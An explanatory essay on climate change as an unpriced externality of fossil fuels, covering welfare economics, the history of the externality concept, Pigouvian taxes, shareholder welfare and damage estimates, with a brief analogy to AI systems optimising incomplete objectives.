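# Climate change as an unpriced cost of fossil fuels, and the comparison with misspecified AI objectives

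## Prices, profit and fossil fuels

Burning coal, oil and natural gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat and warms the planet. The warming harms people worldwide, including many who neither bought nor sold the fuel, and the fuel's price in an unregulated market does not include that harm. Economists therefore treat climate change as an externality, an effect of one party's activity on others that prices do not reflect. They have developed ways to measure and price the harm, and many governments now charge for at least some emissions. More recently, AI researchers and economists have compared a market whose prices omit climate damage with an AI system that has an incomplete objective.

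### Price, marginal cost and profit

A market for bread shows how prices normally relate to costs. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a city where many small bakeries sell identical baguettes. Demand is the number of loaves customers would buy at each price, and it falls as the price rises. No single bakery is large enough to change the price. If the neighbours charge €2.35, a baker who charges more sells nothing, and one who charges less earns less than she could. Each baker therefore takes the price as given and decides only how many loaves to bake.

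Her decision depends on marginal cost, the cost of making one more loaf, which consists of the ingredients and the wages for the time the loaf takes. In the textbook's example, each of the first 120 loaves of the day costs €1.50 to make. After that, the bakery has to run overnight, with overtime pay and higher energy bills, and each further loaf costs €2.60, up to a limit of 180 loaves. Each of the first 120 loaves brings in €0.85 more than it costs, while the 121st would lose €0.25, so she bakes 120 and has a surplus of €0.85 × 120 = €102. Her profit is this surplus minus fixed costs, such as the premises and ovens, which she owes however much she bakes.

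The same reasoning applies to any firm that cannot influence the market price. If it sells Q units at price P and its total costs are C(Q), its profit is PQ − C(Q). If marginal cost, C′(Q), rises smoothly with output, profit is highest at the output where P = C′(Q). Each extra unit up to that output sells for more than it adds to total costs, and each unit beyond it sells for less than it adds.

These decisions in turn affect prices. The baker would stop baking at any price below €1.50 and would bake all 180 loaves at any price above €2.60. Adding up what fifty different bakeries would bake at each price gives the market's supply. In the textbook's city, supply meets demand at a price of €2.00 and 5,000 loaves a day. At that point the last customer is willing to pay exactly €2.00, which is also what the last loaf costs to make. One more loaf would cost more to make than any remaining customer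 would pay.

### The first welfare theorem

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which a market reaches such an outcome. Kenneth Arrow set them out in *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969). In a competitive equilibrium, households choose the purchases they like best among those they can afford, firms choose the output that earns them the most, all of them face the same prices and cannot alter them, and the amounts people want to consume match the amounts available. By the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if markets are universal.

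Arrow called markets universal if a person's well-being depends only on what that person buys, and what a firm can produce doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Loosely, this means there is a market for everything people value, including the effects they have on one another. He also noted the usually unstated assumptions that everyone can know all the prices and that charging them uses no resources.

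The proof starts by assuming that some other arrangement would make one customer better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, the goods she would receive must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought them already. The goods everybody else would receive must cost at least as much as what they have now, since otherwise they could have bought something they liked better. Together, these goods would be worth more than the whole income of the economy. But firms already earn as much as they can at those prices, so they cannot produce a set of goods worth more, and the supposed improvement is impossible.

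The first step of this argument fails when people care about something that has no price. A woman who lives beside a coal-fired factory may want cleaner air much more than she wants another loaf of bread, but she cannot buy it because nobody sells it. The fact that she goes without it therefore does not show that she values it little. If less smoke would make her better off even after she fully compensated the factory's owner for the expense, the market's outcome is inefficient. Economists call this a market failure.

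Arrow qualified the theorem in two ways that matter for climate change. An outcome can be Pareto efficient even if one person owns nearly everything, and Arrow wrote that the theory gives no grounds for accepting what markets produce unless people already accept the distribution of income. He also conceded that markets are far from universal, since most transactions involving future goods have no market today. People who will be born in 2100, for example, cannot pay now to limit warming.

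### Coal, oil and gas

England turned to coal early. The historian John Nef (1977) traced the change to the reigns of Elizabeth I and James I, when pressure on the supply of trees sent the price of firewood soaring. For a long time people used coal mainly for heat. As late as 1800, steam engines used only about a tenth of England's coal output, according to an estimate quoted by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil and repeated in the Soft Machines blog post *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*. Steam power then spread through factories, railways and shipping during the nineteenth century. Commercial oil drilling began in the United States in 1859, at first for lamp fuel, and oil later powered cars, lorries and aircraft. Natural gas became a major source of heat and electricity in the twentieth century, as pipelines carried it over long distances.

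Historians disagree about how much of Britain's growth coal explains. Anthony Wrigley and Kenneth Pomeranz place it at the centre of the Industrial Revolution. The economic historians Clark and Jacks argue in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869* that England's coal reserves added very little to its income. In their account, people burned more coal because population and incomes grew, transport improved, taxes fell and the iron industry developed. No one disputes that coal use grew. Clark and Jacks report that yearly output from the coalfields increased twelvefold over the period, while the inflation-adjusted price in London nearly halved.

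A ton of coal in London cost about 23 shillings in the 1740s. In a model of the trade, Clark and Jacks put shipping and tax at 17 shillings, which would be roughly three quarters of the price. Most of the remainder covered the mine's costs. Miners' labour made up more than 42% of those costs, the return on capital about 20%, and the royalty to the landowner about 9%. The rest paid for craftsmen's wages, timber, rope, candles, fodder for the horses, and coal for the pumps and the miners' hearths.

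All of these payments went to people who could demand them. A miner could refuse to go underground, a shipowner could refuse to sail, a landowner could refuse to let anyone dig, and the state could enforce payment of its duty. The people who would live with the carbon dioxide, most of them not yet born, had nothing to withhold, and the price included no payment to them. The price of oil or gas today likewise covers extraction, transport and a return to whoever owns the deposit. In *Climate Change, ethics and the economics of the global deal*, the British economist Nicholas Stern (2007) wrote that people who damage others by emitting greenhouse gases "generally do not pay".

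### Carbon dioxide and the climate

Coal smoke harmed third parties long before anyone worried about the climate, but most of that harm was local and short-lived. Soot settles or washes out of the air within days or weeks, so the air clears soon after the fire goes out. The people who suffer most live near the chimney and can see where the smoke comes from.

Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Newcastle warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Shanghai. It also accumulates. Stern (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, described the process as a chain. People emit greenhouse gases, which build up into a stock in the atmosphere. The stock traps heat, the heat alters the climate, and the altered climate affects people, most often through water, as storms, floods, droughts and rising seas. Each link is uncertain, and several involve long delays.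 Because warming depends on the stock, the planet keeps heating up after a small fall in yearly emissions, much as a bath keeps filling when someone turns the tap down slightly.

According to the World Meteorological Organization's press release *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026), the average concentration of carbon dioxide in 2025 was 426.8 parts per million, or 153% of its level in 1750. Ko Barrett, the organisation's deputy head, said the gas will affect the climate "not just for years but for decades and even centuries". A power station's owner may thus sell electricity for forty years and cause warming that outlasts the station, the company and all its customers.

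The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) gives the latest yearly total, from the annual carbon budget compiled by an international team of scientists. The team expects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) adds that this figure includes cement production and that the projected change ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so a small increase remains possible. Deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use bring the expected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025 and the highest on record.

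Much of the dip in fossil emissions is due to prices. Emissions from oil fell by an estimated 1.9% after the conflict in Iran and the closure of the strait of Hormuz cut supplies, while those from coal rose by 0.6%. Oil became scarce and expensive, so people burned less of it. But the shortage would have raised the price even if carbon dioxide were harmless, and a higher oil price gives coal users no reason to cut back. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the carbon budget study, warned that a reduction driven partly by geopolitical shocks is no lasting solution. The growth of solar power, wind power and electric vehicles is a more durable influence. His team estimates that it now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

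*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025, and that this warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade. Measured temperatures also include natural swings. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives about 1.47 °C for January to September 2026, a period that included the start of a strong El Niño, a recurring Pacific pattern that releases heat from the ocean.

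If human-caused warming keeps growing at its recent rate, it will pass 1.5 °C in about 2030. Governments agreed to pursue that limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement. The UN Environment Programme now considers exceeding the limit "imminent and unavoidable", as Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 23 October 2026* (2026) reports, and expects current policies to lead to 2.8 °C of warming by the end of the century.

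Stern led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, published in 2006. In a lecture to the American Economic Association on 4 January 2008, he called greenhouse gas emissions "the biggest market failure the world has seen". He had used almost the same words in London the previous November. The claim is partly about size, but Stern also argued that these emissions differ in kind from the local nuisances in economics textbooks. Their causes and effects are global, some of the effects last a very long time, most steps from emission to damage are uncertain, and the damage could be very large and irreversible. He concluded that economists could not rely only on marginal analysis, which weighs the benefit of one more unit against its cost, because the choice is between very different paths for the whole world.

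AI researchers took an interest in the unpriced climate cost of fossil fuels because AI systems can go wrong in a way that looks similar. Engineers build or train an optimising system to maximise a quantity called the objective function, and the system can score well on it while damaging something the designers left out. In the textbook account of the firm, profit has the role of the objective function, and it omits the climate.

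## What counts as an externality

A firm's profit excludes both the climate damage it causes and the losses of rivals it drives out of business. Economists count only the climate damage as an externality. A farmer who loses wheat to a drought worsened by climate change bears an external cost, because the people who burned the coal did not pay for the loss. A shopkeeper who loses customers to a cheaper shop may suffer as badly, but the harm reaches him through prices, and economists generally do not consider it a market failure.

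### From Marshall to Arrow

The concept of an externality grew out of the idea of external economies, the savings a firm gains when its whole industry grows. The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall described them in *Principles of Economics* (1890). For example, toolmakers who settle in the same town can all hire from one pool of trained workers. According to *Positive externalities and R&D*, a comparison of Marshall's views with those of his successor, Arthur Pigou, Marshall presented such gains as a good feature of markets.

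In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou distinguished what an extra unit of investment yields to the investor from what it yields to everybody. When the two differ, investors put too much money into some activities and too little into others, because they care about their own return.

One source of the difference became the modern concept of an externality. It arises when A provides a paid service to B and incidentally helps or harms other people, and it isn't practical to collect payment from those who gain or compensation for those who lose. Pigou's examples of harm included factory smoke, which in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables, added to laundry bills and made people buy extra artificial light. His examples of benefits included the light that a lamp at a private door throws on the street. He proposed taxes on the harmful activities and subsidies for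 the helpful ones.

In another of his cases, a landowner keeps game, and the rabbits overrun the farm next door. The neighbour cannot charge for the damage, unless he is the landowner's tenant, in which case a lower rent can make up for it. The same damage can therefore be an externality on one farm but not on another, depending on whether the rent makes up for it.

Medema (2020), in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*, found almost no discussion of such harms in economics journals between 1920 and the mid-1950s. The Depression and the Second World War took up much of the profession's attention. Many theorists were also working out exactly when competition is efficient, which is far easier if they assume people affect one another only through prices. Frank Knight, one of the few to take up the subject, argued in 1924 that the problem was a lack of ownership. He wrote that drivers crowd a good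 road because nobody owns it, and that a private owner would charge them for using it. The word "externality" first appeared in the economics literature in 1957, in an article by Francis Bator.

Arrow gave the idea its general form in 1969. Suppose that each person's well-being may depend on what everybody else consumes. Arrow treated every such effect as a commodity in its own right, with its own price. My neighbour's coal fire then produces warmth for him and, as a separate product, smoke for me. In simplified notation, let v be what one more unit of a good is worth to its user, let eⱼ be what its use is worth to each other person j, and let q be the cost of supplying it. An efficient outcome requires, for every user of every good:

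v + Σeⱼ = q

When the effect on others is harmful, the eⱼ are negative. If a tonne of coal costs €100 to supply, and burning it does 5 cents of harm to each of 1,000 other people, the total harm is €50, so burning the coal is efficient only if it is worth at least €150 to the user. In an ordinary market nobody charges for the eⱼ, so people burn coal that is worth only €101 to them.

On this account, an externality is a missing market. If people could trade all these extra commodities competitively, the first welfare theorem would apply again. Arrow gave two reasons why they usually can't. First, a seller has to be able to withhold a product from people who don't pay, but no one can supply clean air to one resident and not to the resident next door. Second, each of these commodities has exactly one buyer and one seller, so no competition sets the price.

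In *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, Berta (2017) notes that, under this definition, an externality disappears once a market prices the effect, even if the smoke is still there. Berta also points out that the definition leaves open whether the effect has to be unintended. Read literally, it would cover a punch in the face, which lowers someone's well-being without passing through any market. Some economists, including Ezra Mishan, therefore limited the term to by-products of another activity, as Pigou had done with the word "incidentally".

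### Effects that work through prices

Many textbooks define an externality more loosely, as an effect on third parties. The economist George Stigler's definition, quoted in the American Institute for Economic Research's *What, Exactly, Are Negative Externalities?*, covers any effect on a person who had no part in the decision. This is far too broad, because economies are so interdependent that almost any important activity affects third parties, as the textbook chapter *The Problem of Externalities* points out. For example, someone who buys a house in a small town slightly raises house prices there for everyone else.

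Economists call effects that operate through the market pecuniary, a term that goes back to Jacob Viner in 1931. Tibor Scitovsky built on the distinction in 1954, arguing that competitive markets lose efficiency when people affect one another directly rather than through the market. *A Tale of Two Externalities* illustrates the difference with a winery and a hamburger restaurant. When pollution falls on the grapes, the winemaker gets less wine from the same land and labour. When a Burger King opens in town, McDonald's can make as many hamburgers as before, though it earns less from them.

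A new shop that ruins an old one is the hardest case of this type, since the old shopkeeper suffers a real loss he never agreed to. Pigou had already explained why this loss is not a cost to society as a whole. Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day at €2.00, and a newcomer forces the price down to €1.80. If the old bakery still sells 100 loaves, it loses €20 a day and its customers gain €20. The newcomer can take over some of the sales only by charging less than it would cost the old bakery to keep making those loaves. Customers then save at least as much on each of those loaves as the old bakery used to make in profit. Pigou was answering people who wanted railway companies to compensate the canals, and towns that kept out electric lighting to protect their own gasworks.

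By this argument, the customers gain enough to compensate the old baker in full, but it doesn't follow that anybody will, and he may go bankrupt. Pecuniary effects can thus hurt people badly without being inefficient, and a government may have good reason to help those people.

### Public goods and common resources

Economists often discuss externalities together with public goods. James Buchanan's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* gives the usual definition of a pure public good: it is equally available to everyone in the community, no one can exclude others from it, and an extra user adds nothing to its cost. National defence comes close. Whoever pays for a public good benefits other people without charge, so providing one creates a positive externality. Many externalities are not public at all, however. For example, the game-keeper's rabbits eat one neighbour's crop, and they cannot eat that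 same meal in another neighbour's field.

Even the lighthouse, a favourite example of a public good, fits the definition only loosely. Arrow observed that if only one ship is in range at a time, the keeper can switch off the light whenever a ship that hasn't paid comes near. A market still doesn't work because the keeper and the captain can deal only with each other, and haggling may cost more than the service is worth.

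A common resource, such as a fishery, is also hard to keep people out of, but each user leaves less of it for the others. Viner argued that fisheries and grazing land are overused because nobody charges rent for them. A boat that lands a tonne of cod makes it harder for the next boat to fill its nets, which is an externality between fishermen.

A stable climate is a public good, since one person's enjoyment of it takes nothing from anyone else's. The amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before the planet passes a given temperature is a common resource, and every tonne emitted uses up some of it. The externality is the harm that each tonne emitted does to other people.

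### When an externality is worth correcting

Arrow's condition implies that some harm should continue, because preventing it would cost more than the harm itself. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, made this part of the definition. They complained that the concept was central to economists' criticism of markets and yet lacked a rigorous definition, and they supplied one. Let A's well-being depend on A's own activities, X₁ to Xₘ, and on one activity, Y, that B controls:

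u = u(X₁, …, Xₘ, Y)

An externality exists at the margin if a small change in party B's activity would make party A better or worse off. It is Pareto-relevant if B could change the activity in a way that makes A better off and leaves B no worse off, counting any payment A makes to B.

*Anatomy of Market Failure II*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, uses a front garden to explain when an externality is relevant. A keen gardener spends thousands of dollars on trees and flowers, and the neighbours enjoy the view. One neighbour values the view at $20 and pays the gardener that amount. If the gardener plants more flowers as a result, the externality was relevant. If she already has as many flowers as she wants and keeps the $20, the payment has only moved money from one person to another.

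The externality from carbon dioxide can be relevant or irrelevant in the same way. Suppose that one more tonne does €100 of harm. A factory that could avoid emitting it for €30 is causing a relevant externality, since the people harmed could pay the €30 and still be €70 better off. A hospital that could avoid it only by spending €500 is causing an irrelevant one, even though its tonne warms the planet just as much. Buchanan and Stubblebine concluded that an external effect alone does not justify government intervention, because it may persist even when the outcome is efficient. Their definition does not settle whether the hospital owes the victims anything for the €100 of harm.

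### Railway sparks and hired bees

Sparks from a steam engine fly into a field beside the line and burn a farmer's crop. The railway is carrying passengers for a fare, the fire is incidental, and the farmer took no part in the transaction, so the example seems to fit Pigou's definition perfectly. Whether it does depends on the law. A railway that must pay for every burnt field has a reason to fit its engines with spark guards, and the damage becomes one of its ordinary costs. In nineteenth-century Britain, however, the courts generally excused railways that Parliament had authorised unless they had been negligent. The engines would have thrown the same sparks under either rule, but only the exemption left the cost with the farmer. (Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the railway and the farmer might also strike a bargain.)

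In 1952 the British economist James Meade described an apple orchard beside some beehives. The bees feed on the apple blossom, so Meade wrote the output of honey as H(l, c, x), where l and c are the beekeeper's labour and capital and x is the apple farmer's output. The farmer contributes to the honey but cannot charge for it, so he earns less from an extra tree than it is worth to society, and plants too few. Meade added that the bees may in turn fertilise the trees. His example soon became a standard illustration of an externality.

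In 1973 Steven Cheung checked whether this was true and found that beekeepers and fruit growers in Washington State had been making contracts with each other all along. Some beekeepers even advertised pollination in the Yellow Pages. The market has since grown large. Rucker and his co-authors (2012) estimated that American beekeepers earned about $350 million a year in fees, and described how beekeepers truck their hives from farm to farm each year as the crops bloom. Almonds alone supplied about a third of the industry's income in 2016, according to the Agricultural and Applied Economics Association's *Contracting for Pollination Services*.

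Contracts between a grower and a beekeeper do not solve the whole problem, because bees fly across property lines. According to an Econlib article, bees may fly a mile or more, while the average apple orchard covers a little over 50 acres, so a grower could save money by relying on the hives his neighbours hired. Cheung reported that growers dealt with this by custom. Each was expected to bring in about as many hives per acre as the surrounding orchards, and those who didn't were considered bad neighbours.

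Cheung's finding refutes Meade's example but supports Arrow's definition. Arrow wrote that whether something is an externality depends on how people organise an economy, so the biology of bees and blossom cannot determine whether pollination is one. Pollination turned out to be easy to organise as a paid service, because a grower can count the hives and a beekeeper who hasn't been paid can take them elsewhere. Wild bees provide the same service, but no one can withhold them, so no one gets paid for them.

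### A tonne of carbon dioxide

A power station burns coal, sells the electricity and releases a tonne of carbon dioxide. The resulting warming is incidental to the sale, and the people it harms receive no compensation. Without a carbon price, the emission is an externality under both Pigou's definition and Arrow's.

The world is far from having the missing markets. With a separate commodity for every pair of people, 8 billion people using a single fuel would need 64 billion billion commodities. The problem is much simpler for carbon dioxide, because the harm depends on total emissions and not on who emitted what. Arrow showed that when only the total matters, each person would put the same price on everyone else's contribution. Adding up those prices over all the people harmed gives one charge per tonne that would be right for almost every emitter. But people can't find that charge by trading,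 because no one can buy a cooler climate for herself alone.

Some of the damage from warming works through prices, so estimates of the damage need to separate direct from pecuniary effects. If a drought destroys part of the wheat harvest, the lost wheat is an external cost. The drought also raises the price of the remaining wheat, which costs people who buy bread and enriches farmers whose fields had rain. Adding the higher bread bills to the value of the lost wheat would count part of the harm twice.

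The people who run power stations know that carbon dioxide warms the climate, so the harm is no longer an accident in the everyday sense. It is still incidental in Pigou's sense, because they burn coal to sell electricity, not to cause warming. Several critics think "externality" is a bad name for climate change because the term covers foreseen and unforeseen harms alike.

### The case against the word

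K. William Kapp, a German-born economist, made the earliest of these criticisms in *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950). He argued that firms compete by cutting costs, and that one of the cheapest ways to cut a cost is to shift it onto workers, neighbours or the public. Kapp regarded this shifting as a normal and systematic result of private enterprise, so he thought it was wrong to call it a side effect. He was criticizing the view, which Branco and Henriques attribute to Pigou in their work on water, that a social cost arises when a transaction accidentally harms people outside it.

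Economists can reply that the definition does not require the harm to be rare or innocent. A firm that maximises profit will shift a cost onto others whenever the law lets it and the saving is worth the trouble, which is close to what Kapp said. According to Medema, Pigou thought gaps between private and social interests were pervasive in markets.

His successors are harder to defend. In 1952 William Baumol accused his fellow economists of dismissing external effects as "freakish exceptions", and suspected that this suited "defenders of the existing order" who preferred not to discuss government intervention. Two years later Scitovsky called smoke and noise exceptional, arguing that regulations usually dealt with them. Bator described external effects as unimportant in the article that introduced the word "externality". Kapp's complaint about the economics of his day was therefore fair, though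 it doesn't refute the definition itself.

He was also interested in why some markets are missing. The theory behind the definition takes the existing markets as given and, as Berta notes, does not explain this. If coal companies lobby against a carbon price and win, the market is missing partly because of them, and explaining that takes political history as well as price theory.

The political theorist Alyssa Battistoni, a more recent critic, focuses on power. The law professor Madison Condon discusses Battistoni's book *Free Gifts* in *Is Climate Change an Externality?*. Battistoni accepts Coase's point that pollution takes two parties, since a chimney harms only the people who live near it. But she denies that the parties meet as equals in a market, and describes the burden of social costs as a struggle "between classes with disparate power". Condon suggests treating climate change as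 a moral harm, which could mean suing fossil fuel companies or even prosecuting them for homicide. As a precedent she cites the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required regulators to protect public health and did not refer to an optimal amount of pollution.

The usual reply relies on Arrow's separation of efficiency from distribution. An economist can call climate damage an externality and also believe that the people who bear it are poor, powerless and wronged. Calling harm an externality also doesn't excuse the people who cause it. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian imposes an external cost, and courts still send people to prison for it.

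The separation is not that clean, because what a person would pay to avoid a harm depends on how much money she has. A poor family's lost home may therefore count for less in the total than a rich family's lost view, so inequality affects the measured size of the externality. In theory a government could redistribute income first and then price the harm, but few do, and Battistoni's criticism holds on this point.

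Condon also quotes a rival description of climate change as a problem of replacing dirty technology with clean, and notes that mainstream economists now talk about "innovation failures" as well as externalities. These ideas are closer to Pigou's than they seem, because he considered scientific research the most important case of a benefit that its producers cannot charge for. Too little innovation is therefore itself the result of an externality.

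Her stronger evidence is the catalytic converter. Before carmakers invented it, cleaning up exhaust seemed expensive enough to bankrupt them, and in her account they invented it only because the law threatened to shut them down. Under Buchanan and Stubblebine's test, whether a harm is worth correcting depends on what it would cost to avoid, and firms under pressure can lower that cost.

The last objection is about scale. Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007), in *Law and Economics for a Warming World*, wrote that climate change is "not an isolated externality in an otherwise perfect market system". They gave three reasons why the usual analysis fits it badly. First, the climate will change whether or not governments act, so keeping things as they are is impossible. Second, causes and effects are centuries apart. By their estimate, more than half of the carbon dioxide emitted in 2007 will still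 be in the air in 2107. Third, no one can calculate the odds of the worst outcomes, such as the loss of a major ice sheet.

Many economists would accept all of this and still call climate change an externality, as Stern did while making much the same points. The definition of an externality doesn't depend on its size. Arrow himself listed other missing markets that are also relevant to climate change, such as those for many kinds of risk.

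The phrase "otherwise perfect" does point to a difficulty, since a remedy designed for a single flaw can fail when there are several. Arrow allowed for this when he wrote that governments may have to settle for a "second-best" outcome. For example, a company that controls a country's electricity already keeps its price high by selling less than competing firms would. Charging it for the full climate damage could reduce supply by more than the damage justifies.

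## Why profit-seeking firms emit too much

The owner of a coal-fired power station produces electricity as long as the price covers her marginal cost, which includes fuel, wages and repairs but no payment for climate damage. She therefore keeps producing even when an extra unit of electricity costs society more than it is worth.

### A market with unpriced damage

Suppose that many small coal-fired generators compete to supply a town. Let Q be the number of megawatt-hours they sell in an hour, and P the price of each one in euros. Demand is

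P = 100 − Q

so the fortieth megawatt-hour, for example, is worth €60 to the person who buys it. The private marginal cost, which is what one more megawatt-hour costs the generators themselves, is 20 + Q. It rises with output because the cheapest plants run first. Each megawatt-hour also does €20 of climate damage to people elsewhere, and this is the marginal external cost.

The generators increase output as long as the price covers their own costs. The market therefore settles where 100 − Q = 20 + Q, which gives Q = 40 and P = 60. At the efficient output, the price also covers the external cost of 20, so 100 − Q = 20 + Q + 20, which gives Q = 30 and P = 70.

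The market thus produces ten megawatt-hours too many. The thirtieth is worth as much to its buyer as the cost of generating it plus the damage it does to other people. The fortieth is worth €60 to its buyer and costs €60 to generate, so the buyer and seller gain nothing from it, while other people suffer €20 of damage. The loss per megawatt-hour rises steadily from zero to €20 between the two, so the total loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 10 × 20 = €100 an hour.

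The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let B(Q) be the total value of Q units of electricity to buyers, C(Q) the generators' costs and D(Q) the damage to everyone else. The net benefit to society is B − C − D, which is highest where B′ = C′ + D′. Buyers purchase until B′ equals the price P, and firms produce until C′ = P, so an unregulated market settles where B′ = C′. If extra output does any harm, D′ is positive and the market produces more electricity than the amount that maximizes net benefit.

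A Pigouvian tax is a per-unit tax equal to the marginal external cost at the efficient level of output, which is €20 in this example. With the tax, generators need a price of at least 40 + Q, so they sell 30 megawatt-hours at €70 each and keep €50 after tax on each one. They don't have to know or care about the climate. In the table below, the buyers' gain is what the electricity is worth to them minus what they pay, and the generators' gain is what they keep minus their running costs.

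| Euros per hour | No tax | Tax of €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain | 800 | 450 |
| Generators' gain | 800 | 450 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 600 |
| Climate damage | −800 | −600 |
| Total | 800 | 900 |

Buyers and generators together lose €700 before the government spends the revenue, so both have a reason to oppose the tax. Emissions still cause €600 of climate damage an hour, and the victims receive nothing for it unless the government pays them.

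In this example, the only way to emit less is to sell less electricity. Real firms can also switch to cleaner methods, but without a tax on emissions, a firm that pays for cleaner equipment only lowers its own profit.

### Competition and goodwill

Some owners may want to pay for the damage even if no law requires it. Suppose that the owners of half the town's generators, whose plants are identical to the other half's, give the victims €20 for every megawatt-hour they sell. The price rises to €65. The conscientious owners cut their sales from 20 megawatt-hours to 12.5, and their rivals expand from 20 to 22.5. Total output falls from 40 to 35, which is half the reduction needed to reach the efficient level. But the conscientious owners' gain drops from €400 an hour to about €156, while their rivals' gain rises to about €506.

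The rivals can spend the extra money on new plants. If those are as cheap to build and run as the old ones, the rivals can expand until the price falls back to €60, and then the restraint changes only which firms emit.

A clean firm may lose all its customers to a dirty competitor. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) considers two companies that sell the same product, each able to supply the whole market. If one chooses a clean technology and the other has a dirty one that is cheaper to run, the dirty company makes every sale and the environmental damage occurs anyway.

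Hart and Zingales nevertheless think people exaggerate how far competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a factory can make its product for €50 by a dirty method or €70 by a clean one. At a market price of €80, choosing the clean method costs the owners €20 a unit. At €60, the clean method would lose money, so the clean choice is to close, which costs the owners only the €10 a unit they would have earned from the dirty method. Fierce competition lowers the price and leaves owners with less profit to give up. But closing the factory does little for the climate if a dirty rival replaces its output. Hart and Zingales add that managers and workers may want the firm to survive, and that owners may care less about ethics as they get poorer.

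### What shareholders want

In a 1970 article, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want to "make as much money as possible" within the law and ethical custom. On this view, shareholders who care about the climate can spend their own dividends on it, and governments can deal with pollution.

Hart and Zingales agree that a company should serve its shareholders, but they deny that shareholders want only money. They argue that a shareholder who would spend $100 of her own to prevent $120 of pollution damage would probably want her company to do the same. They accept Friedman's argument when it is applied to charitable gifts, since a shareholder can give a dollar away as easily as the company can. The argument fails when the company can avoid damage more cheaply than anyone else can undo it.

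In their main example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while doing $60 of damage to other people. The clean choice is better for society by $10. Suppose a shareholder counts each dollar of damage to strangers as λ dollars of her own, where λ lies between 0 and 1. She votes for the clean choice if

100 > 150 − 60λ

which means that λ must be greater than 5/6.

Friedman's division of labour works better for carbon dioxide than for most pollution, because preventing a tonne of emissions does the same good anywhere. The shareholder could use her part of the extra $50 to pay someone else to cut emissions. That works only if she can find cuts that are cheap enough and check that they are real.

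Even if most shareholders want the company to be clean, a takeover can make it dirty. In one example, a company's shares are worth $100 in total if it is clean and $150 if it is dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company and announces that anyone who holds out will later get less. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome, so she sells, even though she would have voted against the change. The bidder switches the company to the dirty method and makes $30. No one can make a similar profit by buying a dirty company and turning it into a clean one. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift".

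They note that American law has since made such takeovers harder, partly because companies' defences now force most bidders to win a vote. They think some drift remains because many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. They propose letting shareholders vote on company policy. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*, this would also address Friedman's worry about self-interested managers, because managers would not choose the social goals themselves.

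Shareholder votes would probably lead companies to make the cheap emission cuts but not the expensive ones. If going clean cost the company $10 instead of $50, a shareholder with λ above 1/6 would vote for it. But efficiency requires firms to keep cutting until the last cut costs as much as the damage it prevents, and only shareholders who care about a stranger's dollar as much as their own would vote for that last cut. Friedman proposed leaving such harm to governments. Hart and Zingales doubt that the political process is efficient enough, and companies that profit from unpriced damage can lobby to keep it unpriced.

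### The size of the unpriced cost

In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011), Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus estimated the damage from each American industry's air pollution in 2002. They used a computer model of about 10,000 sources and six pollutants, including sulphur dioxide and fine particles. They added one ton of one pollutant at one source, recalculated the harm to health, crops, buildings and views across the country, and took the increase as the damage from that ton. They repeated this 60,000 times and multiplied each result by actual emissions.

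They then compared the damage with value added, which is an industry's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Coal-fired power stations did $53 billion of damage, 2.2 times their value added. Waste incinerators and oil-fired power stations had higher ratios but did far less damage in total. Early deaths made up 94% of the damage from coal power, so the result depends heavily on the value placed on a life. In the American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the study, the ratio for coal power ranges from 0.8 to 5.6 under different assumptions, but the ranking of industries hardly changes.

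Most of this was local pollution. For power stations, Muller and colleagues also counted damage from carbon dioxide, at about $7.40 a tonne, which raised the ratio for coal to 2.8. Recent studies use much higher values for carbon dioxide. The air has also become cleaner. Stanford University reports that the damage from American air pollution fell by 20% between 2008 and 2014.

Society may still be better off with an industry whose ratio is above one. If coal companies had to pay for the damage, they would cut pollution, output would usually fall and prices would rise, so the ratio would change too. Total damage also differs from the waste caused by leaving that damage unpriced. In the town's electricity market, the damage is €800 an hour, but the waste is only €100.

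Greenstone, Leuz and Breuer (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure Would Reveal Corporate Carbon Damages*, multiplied the direct greenhouse gas emissions of about 15,000 listed companies by $190 a tonne, the US government's estimate of the damage at the time. The damage came to about 44% of the companies' operating profits and 3.1% of their revenue. A few huge emitters raise the average. At the median company, damage was only 3.6% of profit (University of Mannheim, 2023).

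Utilities, materials, energy and transport accounted for 89% of the damage. Damage relative to profit also varied widely within industries. Among diesel railways, it was 31% of profit at the 90th percentile and 14.7% at the 10th. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that total direct emissions would fall by 70% if every company above its industry's median damage per dollar of profit came down to that median. All these figures are rough because few companies report their emissions, and a data firm had to estimate most of them.

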